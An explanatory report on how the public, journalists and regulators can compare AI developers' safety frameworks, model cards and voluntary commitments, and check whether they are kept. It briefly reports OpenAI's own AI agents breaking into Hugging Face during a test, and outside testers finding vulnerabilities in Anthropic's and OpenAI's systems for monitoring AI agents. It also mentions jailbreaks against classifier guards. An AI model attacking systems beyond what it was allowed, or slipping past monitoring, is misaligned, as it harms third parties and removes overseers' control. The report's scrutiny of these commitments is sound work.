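# How the public and regulators tell AI developers' safety commitments apart

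## What do AI developers publish about safety?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish a lot about the dangers of those models and how they intend to limit them. This includes formal policies with numbered versions, documents that accompany individual models, pledges made alongside governments, and essays and posts by chief executives. The companies write nearly all of it themselves, and customers, voters, reporters and officials have little else to help them judge whether one developer is more careful than another. How much they can learn depends first on the kind of document they are reading.

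### The kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are mostly catastrophic: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a system. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides what such a policy should contain into four parts: finding the risks, deciding how much risk is tolerable and how to measure it, choosing safeguards, and settling who decides and who checks. The central rule is that if tests show a model has reached a set level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the company must have a matching level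 of protection in place. Stelling and colleagues hold that the policy should commit the company to pause if it cannot do this.

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's description, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

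A system card, or model card, covers one model. The developer publishes it with the model and reports how it tested the model and what it found, including the results on which the framework's conditional depends. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk, uses these cards as some of the main evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers. Anthropic now also publishes a longer report that covers several models and argues step by step that the danger from them is low. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, the chapter on misalignment (models acting on aims that their makers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

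Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Anthropic's counterpart is a "constitution". The rules in these documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they behave today.

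A voluntary commitment is a developer's public pledge, often made with a government, that no law enforces. A recent example is Anthropic's commitment in autumn 2026 to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company and have access much like an employee's. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its competitors, and its chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with such evaluators. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 between the US administration and six technology companies, advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

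The same essay also contains a stated position, meaning what a developer or its leaders say in public about risk, regulation or the pace of development outside any formal policy. Amodei calls for legislation on five principles, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, but rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (reproduced in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's accompanying text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

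These categories overlap. Anthropic (2026) describes its own safety framework as voluntary, so the framework is also a voluntary commitment, at least where no law applies to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a blog post from 18 November, combines an account of current practice with a position on the pace of development. The company writes that it is pausing internal training or holding back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The post is informative, but OpenAI could abandon the practice it describes more easily than a numbered policy.

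### Where the commitments came from

AI developers began publishing safety commitments only a few years ago. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed with the White House on voluntary commitments that included testing models before release and reporting publicly on their capabilities and limits. Safety frameworks date from the same year. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept, and the first such policy followed in September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic released version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that month.

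At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in May 2025. The count in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* was still twelve that December. Anthropic's policy was already eight months old at the time of the summit, so the summit did not prompt all twelve.

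Legislators then began to build on the frameworks that companies had written voluntarily. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which they submit a framework to the EU's AI Office, and that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. New York and Illinois have passed related laws.

One effect is that some companies now have two frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. The company stated that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company's two frameworks can differ, so readers may get a different idea of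 what it has promised depending on which one they read. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's compliance framework covers offensive cyber capabilities as a systemic risk, but the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy leave them out.

### Who has published a framework

The table combines the Future of Life Institute's evidence on nine developers, collected up to 3 June 2026, with METR's December 2025 list and later information on Anthropic and OpenAI.

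| Developer | Published safety framework | Position as of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026); Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025); Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | June 2026 |
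| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) | June 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | June 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | December 2025 |
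| NAVER | AI Safety Framework | December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | December 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None | June 2026 |
| Mistral | None | June 2026 |
| Z.ai | None | June 2026 |

The titles are a poor guide. Microsoft's only framework has the same name as the second, law-facing document at OpenAI.

The companies under "None" also differ in what they have promised. Mistral and Z.ai (which METR lists under its older name, Zhipu AI) agreed in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. METR names four more signatories in that position: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on METR's list, so their lack of a framework does not break a Seoul promise. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all signed a Chinese set of safety commitments from a research institute under the Ministry of Industry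 and Information Technology. Those commitments include strengthening the assessment of misuse in frontier fields, but none of the three companies has followed up with a policy of its own.

Lists of these policies go out of date quickly. In November 2026, the top entry for Anthropic in METR's *Published company policies* was version 3.4 of the company's policy, the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth that year. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets cite version 3.2, although version 3.3 had taken effect a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI's main framework has changed far less often, but Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming. In that breach, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test.

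### What is said, adherence and adequacy

An outsider can ask what a developer says it will do, whether it does what its own policy says (adherence), and whether the policy, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low (adequacy). Homewood and colleagues distinguish the last two by separating compliance reviews, which test a company against its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which test how well the framework and its implementation address the danger.

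Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a section on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that the company keeps on its website. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a goal from 19 February 2026 that begins, "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method for classifier guards". Classifier guards are filters that screen a model's conversations, in this case for help with chemical and biological weapons, and a jailbreak is a way to get past them. By the target date of 1 January 2027, the method had to match or beat the combined finds of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks.

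Anthropic's commitment is clear enough, with a task, a measure of success and a deadline. The company reports that it finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison and announced the result, so outsiders who believe it kept the promise are largely taking its word.

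Even if the report is right in every detail, Anthropic's safeguards may not be adequate. Anthropic said it set the goal because it may one day face attackers more sophisticated than bounty hunters, including large state-sponsored teams, and it claimed only that success "could put us in position" to stay ahead of them. The filters might still fail against such a team. The goal also doesn't address cyberattacks or loss of control.

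A developer can also follow a weak policy exactly, or break a strict one. Some commitments are worded too loosely for anyone to judge whether the developer has kept them. In a May 2025 version of its policy, since superseded, Anthropic committed that if it could not apply the required safeguards at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The sentence gives no measure of "promptly" or "acceptable", so an outsider cannot tell when the company has fallen short. Homewood and colleagues add that the people who implement a framework know far more about it than everyone else, including the company's own directors and many of its employees.

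### Who reads these documents

A member of the public with a few minutes to spare wants to know whether one company is more careful than another, and whether that matters for the product on their phone. The primary documents are too long for that reader. In Anthropic's August risk report, the summary of findings starts on page 9, and the chapter on misalignment alone runs from page 17 to beyond page 83. Most people therefore see the company's stated position in a headline or a post, which is short and easy to quote but binds the company least.

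A journalist has until evening to establish what is new in an announcement and whether it is true, but can telephone the company and its critics. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November shows that this is not always enough. It appeared within hours of Amodei's legislative proposals. To support a common measure of progress, OpenAI released figures on its models' perplexity, an index of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom, drawing on TechCrunch, reported that the figures came from OpenAI's internal code, that third parties could not verify them, and that OpenAI's own chief scientist conceded that such values are hard to compare between laboratories. A reporter could therefore describe the proposal that day but not check the figures. Changes to a framework are easier to report when the company marks them, as Anthropic does in the redlined copies it publishes for several versions.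 Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies supply no record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible adaptation from a weakened promise.

A regulator has more time than either, and has legal powers. Officials need to know whether a company has broken a rule and whether the rules are strict enough. California law already allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Much depends on the framework's wording, and most of the developers they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, an official with every internal record may still find no breach.

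## What differences can a reader find in the published safety policies?

Every safety framework has to deal with the case where tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold before the company has the safeguards that threshold calls for. Readers can usefully compare what each company promises to do in that case, because keeping the promise could mean losing months to a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI are a useful pair to compare. Anthropic rewrote its clause in February 2026, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its whole framework.

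### One clause at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors, so it has two columns below. The OpenAI column follows version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of it and a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, except for the entry on who decides, which comes from the framework's 2023 text.

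| | Anthropic, if it is well ahead | Anthropic, if its rivals are careful | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | It has such a model, and strong evidence shows that every competitor with one can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | A model reaches a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
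| Promised action | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay both until its own risk reduction matches that of the rivals | Put safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | The company, with regular reports to an internal Safety Advisory Group |
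| Exception | The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic has to match the rivals only "as far as we can tell" | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise |
| What an outsider could observe | A Risk Report every three to six months | The same | Reports on capabilities and safeguards with each model launch |

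Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" only if it crosses the company's threshold for automating research. Its other three thresholds concern known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, and AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage. The research threshold would be crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes ninefold progress. At double the pace, one year would bring two such years of progress, or an 81-fold improvement.

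A model's ability to help a well-funded team design a new pathogen would therefore not be enough to trigger either promise to delay. For that case, Anthropic commits to extending its existing protections to more kinds of use and sharing recommendations with policymakers. In an adjacent column of the same policy, it recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, with safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to that column's recommendations on its own, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for promises.

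Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, because Anthropic is then not well ahead and its rivals are not all careful. Anthropic considers something like this likely enough to plan for. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the clause leaves out, and it promises "a significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though not necessarily a delay.

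OpenAI's trigger is wider, since it covers all three of the company's risk areas, but the resulting action is less definite. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged version 2 clearly better than its predecessor. But it found that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

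At both Anthropic and OpenAI, insiders decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic also requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, to approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' models. An outsider would learn of a delay late or indirectly. Anthropic's next Risk Report could be six months away. OpenAI publishes its reports with model launches, so it may publish none on a model it holds back. The public learned from the press and a blog post that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its already released GPT-6 Astra.

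Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its stock-market flotation. The evidence is thin because an AI system wrote the Swedish article, and its source list cites only the headline and opening of the Financial Times piece. If the activated part is the research threshold, the difference between the two Anthropic columns above now matters in practice, and readers will want to know whether the company thinks it is well ahead.

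### Scoring twelve policies

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published a comparison of twelve companies' complete safety frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in total. For each score, they quote the passage it is based on, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement. Some criteria count more than others towards a company's overall percentage.

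The criteria adapt established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, where a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses one measure of danger and one of how well its safeguards work, and sets the level the safeguards must reach if the danger passes a given level. For a biological threshold, the rule might be that if a model answers more than a given share of expert virology questions, it cannot be released until its filters stop a given share of attacks. An outsider could check a rule like that, but all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

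Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

One criterion is whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because its policy describes a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it fully. The median was zero, so Cohere was one of the few companies to score anything, although it ranked last overall. The overall score is a poor guide to any particular commitment, and a reader who cares about one needs the individual score.

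Stelling and colleagues list three main limits of their study. Companies may not do what their documents promise. The study measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could score highly for a well-written risk officer job description even if the officer is weak. The scores also depend on judgement, for example about how much detail separates 25% from 75%. The choice of benchmark matters too, since someone who doubts that nuclear power is a good model for AI would weigh the same documents differently. Siméon Campos, who led the work that the criteria follow, is also a co-author of the study.

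Some of the scores are also out of date, because at least three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic replaced its framework two months after the study and has amended the new one four times, so its 34%, the top score, belongs to a policy that no longer applies. The new framework could score higher or lower, since Anthropic added reporting duties and removed a promise at the same time.

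Other groups have described the frameworks without scoring them. Stelling and colleagues report that METR, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have analysed what the policies have in common. Such surveys are a good introduction but are less useful for telling companies apart, because two policies can both contain a section on pausing even if one company says it "will" pause and the other says it "may consider" pausing.

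### Why the wording is hard to compare

The most visible obstacle to comparing the policies is discretionary language, such as a statement that the company "may consider" pausing. Stelling and colleagues add that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Many companies also promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance, so outsiders can't assess those safeguards until the risk is close.

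Many thresholds depend on whether a harm would be "severe" or a risk "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. Two policies can therefore look alike even when the companies use the same word for very different levels of harm. Anthropic writes that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and leaves statutory definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, to its separate compliance documents. Anthropic is open about this choice, but readers cannot use the law's definition to interpret the policy.

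Thresholds set relative to competitors are even harder to interpret, because a reader of one company's policy also has to know what the others are doing. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk this way and warned that standards could slip across the industry. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one release with weak safeguards can loosen requirements at all of them without any company violating its own policy. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise offers some protection, but a dangerous model already on the market raises the baseline used to judge the next release.

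Under its safety policy, Anthropic must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards if it judges that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by what others are doing. It must also explain how that information affected its decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to existing risks.

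There is a serious case for flexible safety policies, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own history. A company bound to Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, would have spent effort on some of the wrong things. That policy set a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently. A year later Anthropic decided that the abilities it had described did not warrant the stronger protections, and that reaching the threshold would lead to further testing instead. The policy also specified a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and dangerous ones, but the company later concluded that the science of testing was not mature enough to set the buffer's size. Anthropic reports that its three-month testing schedule led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. It has had to revise its research threshold twice since February 2026, and admits that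 the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Where a company can be fined for breaching its own framework, as in California, every precise sentence in it carries a legal risk, which gives the company another reason to be cautious.

Technical uncertainty explains only some of the vagueness. It is a good reason not to fix the exact test for a dangerous ability years ahead, but a much weaker one for leaving out who decides, who audits the decision and when the public will hear about it. On risk governance, the part of the study that covers these questions, the best practice across companies reached 75% and the median was 20%, the widest gap of the four parts. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that other industries already offer models for governance, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet, which would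 explain why even the best practice on risk analysis reached only 39%. A reader comparing policies can reasonably judge missing names, dates and procedures more strictly than missing test scores.

### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic wrote in its original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. By May 2025, Anthropic opened the policy more bluntly, describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risk below acceptable levels.

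Version 3.0, released in February 2026, ended the unconditional form of that commitment. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the research blog of the policy institute GovAI, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet. It was one of a series of changes, some of them loosening the policy and others tightening it. The table leaves out versions 3.1 and 3.3, which mainly revised definitions and reporting details.

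| Version | Looser, narrower or more general | New or tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing due after six months instead of three; general requirements replace fixed rules such as the sixfold buffer | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
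| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promises to delay now depend on competitors | Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

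Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to hold the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic expects to achieve alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

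Whether Anthropic should have kept its old promise depends on how competitors would react to a pause. The promise was worth keeping if a leading company's pause would shame or frighten others into slowing down, or give governments a reason to act. If competitors would simply overtake Anthropic, the company would have lost its position and done little for safety. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of a prediction about its rivals that had not yet been tested.

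*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments with this change, and that some now place no value on any developer's safety promises. In the autumn, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relayed complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. They include the end of its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop, and a separate compliance framework that Calvin calls weaker, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

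Anthropic's defenders reply that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of bad faith, but it is less helpful to a reader comparing companies in 2025, because the policy's opening stated the commitment without that condition. Anthropic could have made the promise conditional from the start, and readers would have given it less credit.

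OpenAI had loosened a comparable promise ten months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The April 2025 version dropped that limit, according to Fortune (2025), which reported that several experts praised its clearer risk categories and greater attention to models that evade safeguards, while others voiced concern. This revision also added the provision about competitors. OpenAI can now release a model above the old limit if it judges the safeguards sufficient. That may be a better rule, since a dangerous ability behind a strong safeguard can be less of a risk than a moderate one with no safeguard, but it makes the decision depend on OpenAI's opinion of its own safeguards instead of the risk rating.

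OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI went further than its framework by arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. For now, readers need both the blog post and the policy to understand how OpenAI makes decisions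 about training.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, have weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns, so they may have judged borderline changes harshly. "Weakened or eliminated" also covers both a company that attached a condition to its promise and one that deleted it, which is an important difference for someone choosing between them.

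The reviewers' list of broken or softened promises does not include xAI. Its absence shouldn't count in its favour unless someone has checked its earlier policy text, because a company can only retreat from a promise it has made. The same applies to Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other developers without a framework. A careless reader of such a list would rank companies that promised nothing above those that promised a lot and later withdrew some of it.

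### Whether a reader would notice

Anthropic makes changes to its policy easier to follow than most developers do. It commits to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to recording the differences in a change log. A reader can learn from the log that fewer employees now see the unredacted Risk Reports, a detail otherwise easy to miss in a 21-page document. The August Risk Report also has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

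The log is least helpful on the biggest change, version 3.0. Anthropic lists five separate points for version 3.4, but for 3.0 it records only that the update is a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere. Its page of past versions offers marked-up copies for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, though. Anthropic also explains plainly in the new policy's introduction that the approach has changed, so someone who read those pages would have noticed without the log.

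Anthropic opened the announcement of its revised policy by saying that it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and increase transparency and accountability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens similarly, with a sharper focus, stronger requirements and clearer guidance. Both descriptions may be true, but neither opening mentions that a promise had been removed, so someone who read only those lines might miss the change. Readers of the OpenAI announcement could learn about the old "medium" limit from Fortune, or by comparing the new framework with the 2023 document.

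Companies also choose how to label their changes. Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as a minor revision that amended a footnote. The footnote defined which attackers its security had to withstand, and the amendment removed sophisticated insiders from that group. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers in question were more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from an employee stealing the model. A security specialist might accept that reasoning but would want to see the change first, and calling it "minor" gives readers little reason to look.

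Independent archives keep old versions of policies where the companies cannot remove them. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, holds a copy of OpenAI's 2023 framework, so anyone can compare it with the current one. METR's list of published policies serves a similar purpose across companies. Readers still have to compare the texts themselves, which takes hours and some knowledge of which sentences matter.

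Automated trackers can find differences between versions of a policy but are poor at judging which ones matter. ConductAtlas (2026) saves dated copies of company policy pages and flags changes. On 11 August it reported a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had only swapped the link to a featured article on the page, but ConductAtlas wrote in its summary that the framework "now leads with this cybersecurity-focused governance piece". It did rate the change as low in severity and counted one modified sentence, with none added or removed. A journalist who relied on the summary might still have reported a new policy, though comparing the two saved copies would have shown within a minute that the alert could be dismissed.

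These tools will be useful when OpenAI publishes its rewritten Preparedness Framework. The company's safety news page listed nine items between 7 October and 9 November 2026, including a system card addendum and a new Model Spec, but no new framework. Readers who want to judge the next version independently can save a copy of version 2 now and note what happens at each threshold, who decides, and what OpenAI may do if a competitor goes first.

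## Can outsiders check whether commitments are kept?

Comparing two safety frameworks shows what each developer promised, but not whether it followed through. The first comprehensive attempt to check this covered older promises, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House text contains eight commitments but doesn't define what counts as keeping them, so the researchers turned its wording into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, became three indicators: whether the company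 tested its models itself, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered every risk the text lists.

A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

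The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score is weak evidence that signing changed what a company did.

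| Commitment | Average score | Where an outsider would look for proof |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking or tracing AI-generated audio and images | 92% | In the product |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | On the company's website |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | In published research and inside the company |
| Sharing safety information with companies and governments | 53% | Inside the company, or with whoever received it |
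| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | On the company's website |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Inside the company, unless the testers publish |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | On the company's website |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Inside the company |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Wang and colleagues give two averages for the commitment to protect weights because they record Palantir as meeting none of the three indicators in one place and all three in another. The commitment has the lowest score with either average.

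Watermarking had the highest score of any commitment, but the score is inflated because many of the fourteen companies that got full marks make no audio or image models and had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, which would still put watermarking first.

### What a zero means

These scores are hard to interpret, mainly because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that scored zero on the security of its model weights may protect them badly, protect them well without saying so, or develop so few models that it has little to protect. According to Wang and colleagues, only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Google and Microsoft scored zero on that indicator, but it is hard to believe that they took no precautions against rogue employees.

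The need for secrecy justifies some zero scores better than others. A company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief, but each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more. A reward scheme for reporting flaws, however, only works if people know about it, so the eight companies that scored zero for this probably had no scheme covering their AI systems.

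A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps. They rejected some claims, however. For example, Salesforce cited its reward scheme for reporting security flaws but didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

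The scores are therefore more useful for finding questions to ask a company than for deciding whether it broke a commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies specify, when they make a commitment, what evidence would show they had kept it, and suggest that companies could report on each commitment after six months. They praise a page on Anthropic's website that lists the company's commitments beside the actions it says it has taken, but note that the page doesn't establish that those actions were enough.

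### From public pages to inside access

A promise to publish a document is the easiest kind to check, because anyone can look online to see whether the document is there. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish one because the model was not a frontier model.

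It was harder to say whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The White House commitments it signed covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 falls within the commitments if "current" means July 2023, but arguably not if it means the day the model was released. Outsiders can easily see that a document is missing, but they can't tell whether a company broke its commitment without a clear definition of when it had to publish one.

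Other promises leave no public evidence, so checking them requires someone inside the company. METR reported in its *Updates* on 26 March 2026 that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal security systems and its systems for monitoring AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. On 22 October it reported a similar result from a test at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Someone reading the companies' published policies could not have found those weaknesses.

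Testing a model is different from checking the company that made it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about models' capabilities and safeguards. But an outside tester may confirm that a filter works without learning whether managers followed the procedure for approving the release.

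### What outsiders learned only after an accident

Some failures become visible only when someone is harmed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company established only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

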